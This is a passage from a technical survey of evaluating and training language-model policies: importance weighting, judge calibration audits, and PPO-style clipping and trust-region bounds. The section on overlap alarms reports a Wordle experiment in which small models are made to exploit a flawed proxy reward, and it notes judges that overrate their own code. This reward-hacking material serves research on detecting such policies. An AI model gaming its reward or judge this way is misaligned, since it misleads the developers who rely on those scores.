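| Reworded | 0.6% | 95.4% |
| Larger | 0.7% | 82.1% |
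| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% |

For the last three policies, the raw figures amount to only 20 to 35 responses. Smoothing replaces each weight with a value that depends only on the judge's score, so responses with similar scores get similar weights. In principle this loses nothing, because the estimate depends only on how much more often the new policy earns each score.

The higher ESS from smoothing the weights didn't help. The estimates put 47 percent of policy pairs in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Five policies make ten pairs, four of which include the unhelpful policy. A method that always ranked that policy last and guessed the rest would score 70 percent, so the weighted estimates often failed to rank even a deliberately misleading policy last.

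Smoothing can raise the ESS without adding information. The procedure mixes several candidate sets of weights, which can include a constant weight of 1, and chooses the mixture that makes the estimate least variable. By default, it also caps the variance of the weights at 1. Since the ESS fraction is 1/(1 + variance), the cap alone guarantees an ESS fraction of at least 50 percent for any pair of policies.

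Weights this even also can't move the estimate far from the base policy's average, by the same inequality that gave the chi-squared bound on reward error. The unhelpful policy's ESS of 84.6 percent means its weights have a standard deviation of 0.43. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the estimate can differ from the base policy's average by at most 0.21, the product of the two standard deviations. The unhelpful policy's true average was at least 0.25 lower than the others', so these weights could not have given the correct average.

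For the other policies, the smoothed estimates had a typical error of 0.025, almost as low as the 0.022 from scoring new responses. This is probably because these policies were about equally good, so an estimate that always stays near the base policy's average is never far wrong. Such an estimate can't be used to tell which policy is better.

### Unreliable probabilities

One cause of the failure is measurement error in the weights. The copy and the base policy are the same model, so every weight should be exactly 1 and the copy's raw ESS should be 100 percent. It was 26 percent, and the entire shortfall is due to measurement error.

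To get a response's probability under a model, an evaluator feeds the stored text back through the model and adds up the log probabilities of its tokens. Landesberg and Narayan did this through a commercial service. They suspect that the service's results varied from call to call, that it sometimes split the text into different tokens, and that rounding errors accumulated. If the error in a response's log weight were normally distributed, a standard deviation of 1.16 nats would be enough to reduce the ESS to 26 percent. For a 300-token response with independent errors, this corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.07 nats per token.

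The raw weights also had heavy tails. The tail estimates convert to a Pareto k of about 0.9 for the copy and between 1.8 and 7.7 for the other policies, all above the limit of 0.7. After smoothing, k was below 0.1 for every policy. An evaluator who checked only the smoothed weights would have seen good values on both diagnostics.

Outside evaluators have fewer options than developers, who can record the probabilities as the model writes. Landesberg and Narayan found only one hosting service that could reliably return the probabilities of stored text, and the main closed-model providers did not offer this for chat models.

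### Poor coverage

The second cause is that the base policy may not produce the kinds of responses that the new policy produces, which would be a problem even if every probability were exact. Landesberg and Narayan measure this with *target-typicality coverage*, the share of the base policy's responses that are typical of the new policy. Coverage was 80 percent for the copy, 49 percent for the reworded policy, 26 percent for the unhelpful one and 19 percent for the larger model. They recommend against reweighting when coverage is below 70 percent.

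Their argument for this is a lower limit on the standard error. Let T be the set of typical responses. Write α for the share of the new policy's responses that fall in T and β for the share of the old policy's, so that β is the coverage. Suppose that repeated ratings of the same response in T have a standard deviation of at least σ. Each old response contributes w times its rating to the estimate, so rating noise alone gives the contribution a variance of at least

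σ² × (average of w² over the old policy's responses, counting only those in T).

The average of w, counted the same way, is α, because the weights turn the old policy's probabilities into the new one's. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, α² is at most β times the average of w². The average of w² is therefore at least α²/β, and with m old responses

standard error ≥ σ·α/√(β·m).

This allows for equal weights throughout T. The weights generally differ, which makes the limit larger by a factor of √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies within T only.

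That extra factor matters far more here than coverage. With σ = 0.1 and 4,961 new responses, rating noise gives a standard error of 0.0014. Coverage of 19 percent raises this to at most 0.0033, which would be precise enough to rank most policies. But Landesberg and Narayan estimate that, for the larger model, coverage and the extra factor together multiply the standard error by 24, to 0.034. The reworded policy had much better coverage, 49 percent, but a worse combined factor, 61. These factors are rough because they depend on the same unreliable probabilities, but they show that coverage alone is a poor guide to the error.

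The limit also depends on σ. This benchmark weighted calibrated scores from a judge running at temperature 0, which should give nearly the same score each time. If σ is close to zero, so is the minimum error implied by the formula. The estimates can still be bad, because the derivation leaves out the variation between different responses, but the formula can't be used to show that they are. Smoothed weights also avoid the limit, by accepting bias in exchange for less variance.

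A simulation gives cleaner evidence that coverage matters, because its weights were exact. Landesberg and Narayan generated sequences of 25 to 400 tokens from known distributions. For medium and large changes in policy, coverage fell from above 80 percent at 25 tokens to below 1 percent at 400, and the typical error of the weighted estimate grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5. Scoring new samples instead gave an error of about 0.01 at every length.

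The 70 percent threshold is closely tied to the benchmark. No policy there had coverage between 49 and 80 percent, so a threshold of 50 percent would fit the results equally well. An exact copy has β equal to α, so a policy with no drift would have coverage of roughly 80 percent. The formula gives no particular reason to choose 70 percent either, since coverage at that level raises the standard error by at most 20 percent. Landesberg and Narayan say their defaults suit evaluations with about 5,000 prompts and differences of about 0.02, and they suggest that others derive their own. If T holds the top-scoring responses that make up 90 percent of best-of-2's output, coverage is 68 percent, so the rule would reject best-of-2 even though its ESS is a healthy 75 percent.

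### Scoring new responses

Generating new responses avoids importance weights altogether. The judge scores them, the calibration curve converts the scores, and the average is the estimate.

| Method | Pairs ranked correctly | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Old responses, raw weights | 38% | 0.160 |
| Old responses, smoothed weights | 47% | 0.025 |
| New responses, raw judge scores | 91% | 0.083 |
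| New responses, calibrated scores | 92% | 0.022 |
| New responses, calibrated with length | 94% | 0.026 |

These figures are averages over sample sizes from 500 to about 5,000 and different numbers of gold labels. The typical errors exclude the unhelpful policy. Most of the improvement in ranking comes from using new responses. Calibration mainly corrects the level of the scores, which matters for judging how good a policy is as well as which policy is better. Doubly robust estimates, which add a weighted correction from old responses, ranked at best 94 percent of pairs correctly, so the old responses added nothing useful.

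Calibration also makes reliable error bars possible. Intervals around the raw judge averages never contained the true value, because the judge's bias was much larger than its sampling error. Intervals that used calibrated scores but treated the calibration curve as exact contained it only 15 to 52 percent of the time. Landesberg and Narayan reached about 95 percent by refitting the curve on many random resamples of the data and adding the average error on the labeled responses to the estimate.

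Using all the prompts and gold labels for 5 percent of the base policy's responses, the method ranked 99 percent of pairs correctly. It cost about $4 in total, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 score everything.

Some evidence also comes from human labels. According to the documentation of the accompanying software library, *CJE*, two judges overestimated how often medical answers met physicians' criteria, by 24.5 and 13 percentage points. After calibration on 5 percent of the physicians' labels, the estimates were within about 2 points. This was a single run on existing labels. The library's current version has dropped reweighting of old responses, which remains only in an old version that the developers no longer update.

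Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, reach a similar conclusion while studying a different problem. In their setting, users choose which model to use, so a programmer with a difficult project may pick a particular assistant and also be harder to satisfy. Usage logs therefore confound model quality with the kind of person who chose the model. They prove that an evaluator can recover each model's value by rerunning the models on stored prompts and collecting ratings in a small experiment that assigns models at random. The logs are not needed for this, but they can make the estimates more precise.

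Their theorem still needs a form of overlap. The rerun models must produce only kinds of responses that the experiment could have produced and rated. Generating new responses removes the need for overlap between the old and new policies, but the labels used to interpret the scores must still cover what the new policy writes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* has a similar rule for scores. If more than about 5 percent of a new policy's judge scores lie outside the labeled range and the curve is flat at its ends, an evaluator should report only the policies' ranking.

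### The transport audit

Even when all the scores are within range, the calibration curve can be wrong for a new policy. A score of 0.8 may correspond to a different average gold score when the answers are longer or more flattering than the base policy's. The calibration carries over if the average residual, the gold score minus the calibrated score, is zero on the new policy's responses.

In the three-response example with a false answer C, the judge scores A, B and C at 1, 0 and 2, but their true values are 1, 0 and −1. Because the judge scores C higher than A, a curve that never decreases can't assign C a lower value than A. The best fit on the starting policy's responses therefore assigns 0.67 to both A and C, and 0 to B. The estimated average for the starting policy is 0.4, which is exactly right. For the current policy, the estimated average is 0.47 but the true average is −0.3, so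 the average residual is −0.77.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend labeling 50 to 200 randomly chosen responses from the new policy and using a t-test to check whether the average residual differs from zero. If it does, the evaluator should recalibrate on that policy's responses or decline to report the policy's average.

The copy, the reworded policy and the larger model all passed. The unhelpful policy failed with an average residual of −0.31, so the calibrated judge overrated it by nearly a third of the scale. The judge still correctly ranked it below the other policies.

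The audit also worked in a second experiment, on programming problems, where the gold reward was whether the code passed its tests. Two policies with different instructions passed the audit. A deliberately bad policy failed, with an average residual of −0.28. GPT-4o mini, which was also the judge, overrated its own code and failed with an average residual of −0.065.

How small a bias the audit can find depends on the number of labels, m, and the standard deviation of the residuals, s. For an 80 percent chance of detection at the usual 5 percent significance level, the bias must be at least about

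2.8·s/√m.

If s is 0.2, the smallest bias an audit can detect is 0.079 with 50 labels, 0.056 with 100, and 0.040 with 200. Landesberg and Narayan used a stricter significance level because they tested four policies at once, which raises the threshold for 100 labels to 0.067. A bias of 0.31 is therefore easy to detect, but a developer comparing two good policies may care about a difference of 0.02, and detecting a bias that small takes about 785 labels. Residuals vary more for code, where each gold score is either 0 or 1. If s is 0.38, the smallest bias an audit can detect with 100 labels is 0.11, so an audit of that size would usually have missed the judge's preference for its own code.

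Passing the audit therefore means only that any bias is probably too small to detect with that number of labels. The current library can also return "inconclusive", and it marks unaudited calibrations as "not checked". According to its documentation, without an audit, the confidence intervals don't account for the chance that the calibration fails on the new policy.

A test of the mean can also miss errors that cancel. A judge that overrates half of a policy's answers by 0.2 and underrates the other half by 0.2 passes, even if the overrated answers are the ones that give medical advice. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals separately in ten bands of judge scores. But with 100 labels, each band has only ten, and the smallest detectable bias in a band is about 0.18.

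Rare errors are even harder to detect. If the judge overrates 1 percent of responses by 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average rises by only 0.008, and a sample of 100 responses has a 37 percent chance of including none of the overrated ones. The effect on the average is small only while these errors are rare, and training may make them common.

### Policies trained to please the judge

The five policies differed in model size, instructions and random seed, but none had been optimized against the judge. The unhelpful policy comes closest to an adversary, but it was instructed to mislead users, not to earn high scores. The three successful audits show that a calibration can stay valid across ordinary differences between models. They provide little evidence about a policy after thousands of updates to raise the judge's score, when the gap between proxy and gold reward tends to widen. An audit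 also applies only to the version of the policy that wrote the labeled responses, so a developer would need to repeat it as training continues.

Calibration also doesn't make the judge much safer to train on. A calibration curve that never decreases can't reverse the order of two responses, so best-of-n will choose the same winner unless a flat part of the curve creates a tie. In the three-response example, calibration removes C's lead over A, but C's calibrated advantage under the current policy is still +0.2, while its true advantage is −0.7. Training would therefore continue to make C, the false answer, more common. Including length in the calibration can change the order, but it corrects only one known bias.

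### Overlap alarms and reward hacking

A low ESS can't by itself show that a policy has begun to exploit its reward, because ESS is calculated from the importance weights and doesn't depend on the rewards. A test that used only the weights would be useful, since labels from every new policy cost money.

The ESS might still be a useful warning if policies that exploit their reward usually drift further than policies that improve. Roussel (2026), in *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this with a small language model that plays Wordle. The player has six turns to guess a secret word and learns after each guess which letters are right. Roussel allowed only 156 words and so could compute every probability exactly, avoiding the measurement errors of the Chatbot Arena test. The true score rewarded solving the game quickly,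 while the proxy reward gave too much credit for correct letters in the wrong place.

Roussel first tried to produce reward hacking through ordinary reinforcement learning, and failed seven times. In several of the runs, the policy got better at Wordle instead. Under the first versions of the proxy, exploiting the flaw gained only about 0.03 or 0.04 per game, too little to outweigh the reward for playing well. Roussel then rewarded the total over all turns, which made long games worth about 1.2 more than quick solutions. In that run the policy started to prolong games, but it had stopped by the end of training. Removing the KL penalty did not produce a hacking policy either.

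To produce the hacking policies, Roussel therefore wrote a program that exploited the proxy and trained the model to imitate its moves. One resulting policy at first appeared to qualify, with a true score 0.051 below the original model's, but two repetitions gave differences of −0.002 and +0.002. Roussel withdrew the first result, which came from a noisy comparison in which the policies had played different secret words.

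Roussel then estimated each policy's proxy reward from 2,000 games played by a behavior policy that chose a random word 15 percent of the time. Roussel treated an effective sample size (ESS) below 5 percent as an alarm.

| Policy | True score | ESS | Rare words | Proxy, measured | Proxy, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly retrained | about the same | 64% | 5% | 0.39–0.40 | 0.40 |
| Trained on the flawed proxy, no hacking | about the same | 48% | 2% | 0.38 | 0.40 |
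| Degraded | lower | 12% | 12% | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Much better player | higher | 3% | 1% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Withdrawn hacking policy | about the same | 0% | 12% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Mild hacking, solves more games | slightly lower | 0% | 15% | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Lightly trained hacking | lower | 0% | 16% | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Severe hacking | much lower | 0% | 15% | 0.53 | 0.53 |

All three confirmed hacking policies set off the alarm, and so did the much better player, but the degraded policy did not. The alarm detected change, whether good or bad. It also didn't show that an estimate was wrong, since the estimates for the better player and the severe hacking policy were almost exact. With so few effective games, though, nobody could have known those estimates were accurate without playing new games.

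The average weight is more informative about the mild hacking policy. The ESS fraction is always at least the average weight divided by the largest weight. This policy's largest weight was 64 and its ESS fraction was below 0.5 percent, so its average weight must have been below 0.32. It should have been about 1, so the 2,000 games contained very little of what this policy usually does.

Roussel also compared the mild hacking policy with a harmless one whose weights had nearly the same variance. Four of the six measures, including ESS, separated the two. But none of the six met the test for being specific to hacking, which required a measure to track the gap between proxy and true score more closely than it tracked the variance of the weights, by a margin set in advance. This result is weak evidence either way, because Roussel had to estimate the gap from the same unreliable weights.

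The "rare words" column looks more promising. It gives the share of a policy's guesses that the behavior policy would make almost only by random exploration. This share was at most 5 percent for the harmless policies and at least 15 percent for the confirmed hacking ones. Roussel treats it as a way to decide which policies to test first, not as a detector. The withdrawn policy solved more games than the original model and its true score had not fallen, yet 12 percent of its guesses were rare, the same share as for the degraded policy. All the hacking policies also learned from similar scripted programs, so their unusual words may reflect those programs more than hacking in general. The measure would miss a policy that exploited its reward using familiar words, and Roussel did not build such a policy.

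The experiments used one small model and a single seed for the estimates, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. In every case, Roussel identified hacking by having the policy play new games and checking the true score, which is equivalent to labeling a new policy's responses.

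## PPO's clipping rule and what it bounds

PPO usually trains on each batch for several updates. After the first update, the advantage estimates are for an earlier version of the policy. Clipping makes it workable to keep using the batch, but it doesn't limit how much the probability of a whole response can change, or how far the policy can drift over many batches.

### The trust-region bound

The new policy's improvement in average reward over the old policy exactly equals the sum of the old policy's advantages for the actions the new policy takes in the situations it reaches. But the batch contains only situations that the old policy reached, so algorithms like PPO use those instead. The resulting estimate, called the surrogate, has the right value and slope when the two policies are equal, and becomes less accurate as they move apart.

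Suppose a response has two tokens and earns a reward of 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise. The old policy gets each token right half the time, so its average reward is 0.25. If the new policy gets each right 60 percent of the time, both tokens of a correct response have a ratio of 1.2. The surrogate adds the two gains separately, as 0.25 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.10, and predicts an average reward of 0.35. The true average is 0.36. If the new policy gets each token right 70 percent of the time, the surrogate predicts 0.45 and the true average is 0.49. Doubling the change quadruples the error, from 0.01 to 0.04, because the surrogate omits the effect of changing both tokens at once. A response with T tokens has T(T − 1)/2 pairs of tokens, so the error can also grow with the square of the length.

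Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a general version. They measure the change in policy by total variation, the amount of probability that an update moves from some actions to others. Let α be the largest total variation in any situation. Then

new policy's return ≥ surrogate − 4εγα²/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest absolute advantage and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) acts as the horizon, so the error term grows with its square. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, the term is almost four times the largest advantage, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. Schulman and colleagues point out that following the theory exactly would require very small steps. Their algorithm instead maximizes the surrogate within a fixed limit on the update's average KL divergence, and the policies within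 that limit form the trust region.

Language-model training usually doesn't discount rewards, which makes 1/(1 − γ) infinite. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, therefore derived two error terms for responses of at most T tokens and rewards between −ξ and ξ. Both are valid:

2ξT(T − 1)α² and 4ξ × (total variation summed over the response's tokens, on average).

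In the two-token example with 60 percent accuracy, the first term gives 0.04, four times the actual error. For long responses, both terms stay small only if the update is extremely small. With rewards no larger than 1, keeping the second term below 0.1 requires a summed total variation below 0.025, or about six millionths per token in a 4,096-token response. Practical updates are far larger, so the theory explains why smaller updates are safer but not how large an update can safely be.

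### The clipped objective

PPO replaces the limit on KL divergence with a change to the objective. For a token with ratio r and advantage A, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximize

min(r·A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2)·A),

where clip replaces a ratio outside the band with the nearest end of the band. The table traces the rule for advantages of +1 and −1.

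| Advantage | Ratio | r·A | Clipped term | Objective | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 (inside) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Raises the probability |
| +1 | 1.5 (above) | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.5 (below) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Raises the probability |
| −1 | 0.9 (inside) | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | Lowers the probability |
| −1 | 0.5 (below) | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 1.5 (above) | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers the probability |

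The gradient disappears only when a token's probability ratio has left the clipping range in the direction its advantage favors. If a token with positive advantage has become much less probable, or one with negative advantage much more probable, the gradient remains, so training can reverse the change.

In the original tests on seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues scaled scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. Clipping the probability ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2 gave an average score of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best KL penalty and −0.39 with neither. The last average was negative because of one task on which unrestricted updates did worse than a random policy. A narrower clipping range of 0.9 to 1.1 scored 0.76, and a wider one of 0.7 to 1.3 scored 0.70.

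*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) separates the effects of clipping and weighting in a small experiment. It trained a model with about a billion parameters on GSM8K, using each batch for 32 consecutive updates. With clipped ratios, accuracy was 53.8 and 52.1 percent in two runs, close to the 52.6 percent from training on fresh responses. Making no correction for stale responses gave 48.1 and 49.1 percent. Using the ratios without clipping gave 48.0 and 46.3 percent, so weighting alone did not help. A few tokens with very large ratios can distort the update more than uncorrected staleness does.

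### What clipping leaves unbounded

Clipping doesn't keep a ratio inside the band. Every ratio equals 1 at the start of a batch, so the rule is inactive on the first update, and one large step can push a token's ratio well past the limit. A zero gradient doesn't bring the ratio back, and updates aimed at other tokens keep moving it because all tokens share the same network parameters. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also concludes that PPO can't enforce a strict trust region.

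A Stanford student project, *Sample-Efficient RLOO via Off-Policy Rollout Reuse* (Zhaoyang Li, 2025), trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles and clipped the probability ratio for each whole response at 0.8 and 1.2. The estimated KL divergence from the behavior policy averaged 13.7 nats when each batch was used eight times and 33.6 nats when each was used 16 times. The estimate is half the mean squared log ratio, so at 13.7 nats a typical response had become about 190 times more or less probable.

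Even if every token's ratio stayed within the band, the probability of the whole response could still change enormously. If a thousand tokens each have a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000, so the response becomes about 21,000 times as likely. Real responses contain ratios both above and below 1, which partly cancel. But PPO often gives every token in a response the same advantage, which tends to push their probabilities in the same direction.

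The band also moves with the policy, because the ratios start again at 1 with each new batch. The permitted changes therefore compound, as in the three-response example. The formula doesn't include the data policy, so an answer that the reward model overrates can have a positive advantage in every batch. A separate KL penalty to the starting model is meant to limit total drift.

Clipping doesn't make it safe to reuse a batch indefinitely either. In *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained PPO on ten Atari games and found that making more than the usual four passes over each batch lowered performance. Doubling the number of environments run in parallel fully offset the loss from doubling the passes. More parallel environments also raised the ESS, but they made the data more varied too,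 so better overlap may not be the whole explanation.

### How advantages go stale

The ratios are only half of PPO's objective, and the advantages can be wrong too. In its original form, PPO estimates them with its value function, V, which predicts the reward still to come from a given point. The usual method is generalized advantage estimation, from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It starts from the surprise at each step,

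δₜ = rewardₜ + γV(next point) − V(this point),

and adds up later surprises with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0, the estimate relies on the value function for everything after the next step. At λ = 1, it is the actual outcome minus V at the current step.

Suppose the current policy solves a problem 50 percent of the time from a certain point, and 60 percent of the time after writing a particular token there. With no discounting, that token's advantage is +0.1. An earlier policy did worse after writing this token, so a value function fitted to its behavior predicts 0.3 before the token and 0.2 after it. With λ = 0, the estimated advantage is −0.1, and training makes the token less probable even though it helps the current policy.

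Setting λ = 1 gives an advantage estimate of 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.3 on average. This is too high by 0.2, but the error is the same for every token the policy could have written at that point, so it cancels out of the average gradient. Schulman, Moritz and their coauthors prove that this holds however inaccurate the value function is. However, setting λ = 1 also makes the gradient noisier, and they found that intermediate values worked best.

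The proof assumes that the current policy wrote the rest of the response, but in an old batch the earlier policy wrote it. That policy succeeded only 20 percent of the time after this token, so the λ = 1 estimate is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, which again has the wrong sign. Correcting the estimate requires the ratios of all the later tokens, but PPO uses only the ratio of the token itself.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which replaces the value function with a group's mean reward and divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Its training run used 64 responses per question and updated the policy once per batch, so the advantages were based on the current policy's responses. With more updates per batch, the mean still describes the policy that generated the responses. If that policy solved a problem 25 percent of the time and the current one solves it 75 percent, a correct answer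 is 0.75 above the old mean but only 0.25 above the current one.

This error also cancels on average if every response has the correct importance weight, because it is the same for all responses to a prompt. It still adds noise, and clipping the weights makes the cancellation inexact. *RAPID* (2025) therefore weights the group mean as well as the gradient. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) instead keeps the older policy's mean and standard deviation and derives a lower bound on the improvement that remains possible.

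Group averages can bias advantage estimates even in a fresh batch. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that groups of up to eight tend to understate advantages on hard prompts and overstate them on easy ones. If a policy solves a problem 5 percent of the time, a correct answer's true advantage is 0.95 before dividing by the standard deviation. A group of eight provides a signal only if at least one answer is correct, so the mean is at least 0.125 and the estimated advantage is at most 0.875. The effect on training is milder than this suggests because, averaged over all groups, including those with no signal, subtracting the mean shrinks the gradient by the same one-eighth for hard and easy prompts. Dividing by the standard deviation does change how much different prompts count.

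A single wrong score can do more damage. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) describes how an extreme output from a reward model shifts the mean for the whole group. If five responses deserve scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, their normalized advantages run from −1.5 to +1.5. If the reward model gives the middle response a 10 instead, the other four all fall below average, with advantages between −0.58 and −0.42, and the best of them is only slightly ahead of the worst.

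| Source of error | Would correct importance weights remove it? |
|---|---|
| An older policy wrote the later tokens | Yes, if the weight includes those tokens' ratios |
| The group mean describes an older policy | Yes, on average, with whole-response weights |
| The value function describes an older policy, and λ is below 1 | No, unless developers also refit it |
| The group is small | No |
| The reward is wrong | No |

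The first two corrections require multiplying many ratios together, and the product varies so much that the added noise can outweigh the benefit. Correcting wrong rewards requires new labels instead. In one variant of its method, *DeepSeekMath* kept retraining its reward model on the latest policy's responses, mixed with 10 percent of older data.

### One ratio for the whole response

Rewards usually apply to whole responses, so Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the ratio should too. Their method, GSPO, takes the geometric mean of the token ratios:

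s = (response's probability under the current policy / its probability under the behavior policy)^(1/T).

GSPO gives every token in a response the same ratio, the geometric mean of the individual token ratios, so it clips either the whole response or none of it. The unclipped range is narrow, from 0.9997 to 1.0004. If each of a thousand tokens has a ratio of 1.01, their geometric mean is also 1.01, so GSPO would clip the response even though PPO would not clip any of its tokens.

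Because the geometric mean takes a root that depends on response length, the same band allows long responses to change more than short ones. The band allows a whole-response weight between 0.97 and 1.04 for 100 tokens, 0.74 and 1.49 for 1,000, and 0.05 and 55 for 10,000. The geometric mean can also hide changes that cancel. If half the tokens have a ratio of 1.25 and half have 0.8, the mean is exactly 1.

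The correct importance weight would be the full product of the token probability ratios, but GSPO uses their geometric mean. Inside the clipping band, this mean multiplies the gradient by almost exactly 1, so GSPO works mainly by excluding responses. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this by removing the weights from a close variant of GSPO while keeping the clipping. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped.

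Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with a tuned version of GRPO on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. One update changed about 10 percent of the subnetworks used for a given response, which made individual token ratios change sharply. GRPO trained normally only with a procedure that replayed the old routing. GSPO trained stably without it and reached higher accuracy on mathematics and programming with the same amount of computation, even though it clipped about 100 times as many tokens. The extra tokens that GRPO used therefore did not make up for the noise in their ratios.

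GSPO's benefit over token-level clipping may depend on the model. In the GSM8K experiment with 32 updates per batch, GSPO reached 52.3 and 53.1 percent, no different from token-level clipping. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) also notes that a shared ratio hides differences between tokens and that a narrow clipping band can slow learning.

### Limiting divergence directly

Qi and colleagues keep the token-level test but object to measuring change by a ratio. In a given context, the total variation between two policies is half the average of |r − 1| over tokens sampled from the behavior policy. PPO checks |r − 1| only for the one token sampled in that context, a single value that is a very noisy estimate of the average.

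| Change in a token's probability | Ratio | PPO's band | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | Outside | 0.0099 |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | Inside | 0.19 |

The paper's method, DPPO, blocks an update when the divergence from the behavior policy already exceeds a threshold and the update would move the token's probability further away. Computing the divergence over a full vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version uses the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. Any threshold between 0.01 and 0.19 reverses PPO's decision in both rows. A more detailed version that tracks the 20 most probable tokens performed about the same.

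To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound algorithm should score close to 100 percent. Methods with no limit on the update collapsed, even at a very low learning rate, while DPPO came close to a perfect score. When they looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent the collapse, they found it was enough to block updates that penalize a token whose probability has already fallen by 0.5 or more. These made up at most 0.5 percent of all updates.

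This is strong evidence that some limit is necessary, but it doesn't show that ratios are the wrong way to set one. A token whose probability has fallen by 0.5 has a ratio of at most 0.5, so PPO's rule would block the same updates. The better evidence against ratios is that a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned considerably faster when Qi and colleagues removed clipping for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Most of the tokens that ordinary clipping had affected were rare.

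The choice of old policy also mattered. Many training libraries recompute the old probabilities with the training software and use those in the ratio. Runs that did this collapsed, but runs that used the sampling software's original probabilities did not. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman had shown that clipping can be done relative to any recent policy, but this seems not to hold when the two kinds of software compute different probabilities.

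In five larger mathematics experiments, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than clipped GRPO and finished with higher scores on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It also raised a learned reward faster in two chatbot experiments. This faster rise shows better optimization but doesn't show that the answers were better, because a faster optimizer also reaches the reward model's errors sooner. Some outside evidence of quality comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with a fixed baseline's. The DPPO-trained policy won 80.9 percent of these comparisons after adjustment for length.

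Several other proposals follow the same idea. *BandPO* (2026) converts a divergence limit into a separate ratio band for each token. If a token's probability may change by at most 0.05, the band is 0.94 to 1.06 for a token with probability 0.9, but its upper end is 6 for a token with probability 0.01. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) replaces the ratio test with an estimate of the KL divergence that takes little compute. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes DPPO for applying the same threshold to every token. It sets stricter limits on early tokens, which affect everything after them, and also limits the divergence accumulated so far.

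### Bounds for long responses

Long responses remain a problem even with a limit on each token. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to tighten the older bound in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*. That bound assumes that the mismatch between the two policies' contexts grows in proportion to the number of tokens. KL divergence adds up over tokens, but total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so this limit on total variation grows more slowly. They tightened the bound further by using the divergence of the whole response instead of a worst case at every position.

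The table shows their bounds on the surrogate's error for a response of 4,096 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1. The largest KL divergence at any token, δ, is 0.0001 nats, and the largest total variation at any token, τ, is 0.005. For the whole response, the KL divergence is 0.01 nats and the total variation is 0.05.

| Bound | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Older bound | T(T − 1)·δ | 1,677 |
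| Slower growth of the mismatch | (4/3)·T^1.5·δ | 35.0 |
| Whole-response KL | 2T·√(δ × KL) | 8.2 |
| Whole-response total variation | 4T·τ × total variation | 4.1 |

The guarantees are still useless in this example, although the best bound is 409 times tighter than the older one and Li and colleagues describe their guarantees as non-vacuous. A total variation of 0.05 means the average reward can't change by more than 0.05, but the guarantee applies only if the surrogate improvement exceeds 4.1. With the other numbers unchanged, the bound falls below 0.05 only for responses shorter than 50 tokens.

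All these bounds depend on the largest divergence at any token. Clipping can't control that maximum, because dropping a token from the loss leaves the two policies as far apart as before. Clipping can also let through very large gradients, because PPO leaves high ratios unclipped when the advantage is negative. For example, if the sampling software gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training software gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900 before any learning has taken place. (Li and colleagues print the two probabilities the other way round.)

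Their alternative excludes every response in which any token's divergence is too large. On an 8-billion-parameter model, this kept training stable and AIME scores rising, while PPO clipping did worse than unclipped token ratios. The GSM8K result was the opposite, but the mismatch in that experiment came from deliberately reusing old batches, while this one came mainly from differences between the two kinds of software. The successful runs allowed a KL divergence of up to 0.05 nats at a single token, 500 times the value in the table. Their stability is therefore evidence that the method works in practice, but the bounds don't explain it.

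## Training on stale rollouts: when advantage estimates collapse

Many large training runs use rollouts (responses the model generates for its own training) that are ten, a hundred or more updates old. Most of these runs use problems with checkable answers, so when a run collapses, the likely cause is sampling error rather than reward error.

### Why rollouts go stale

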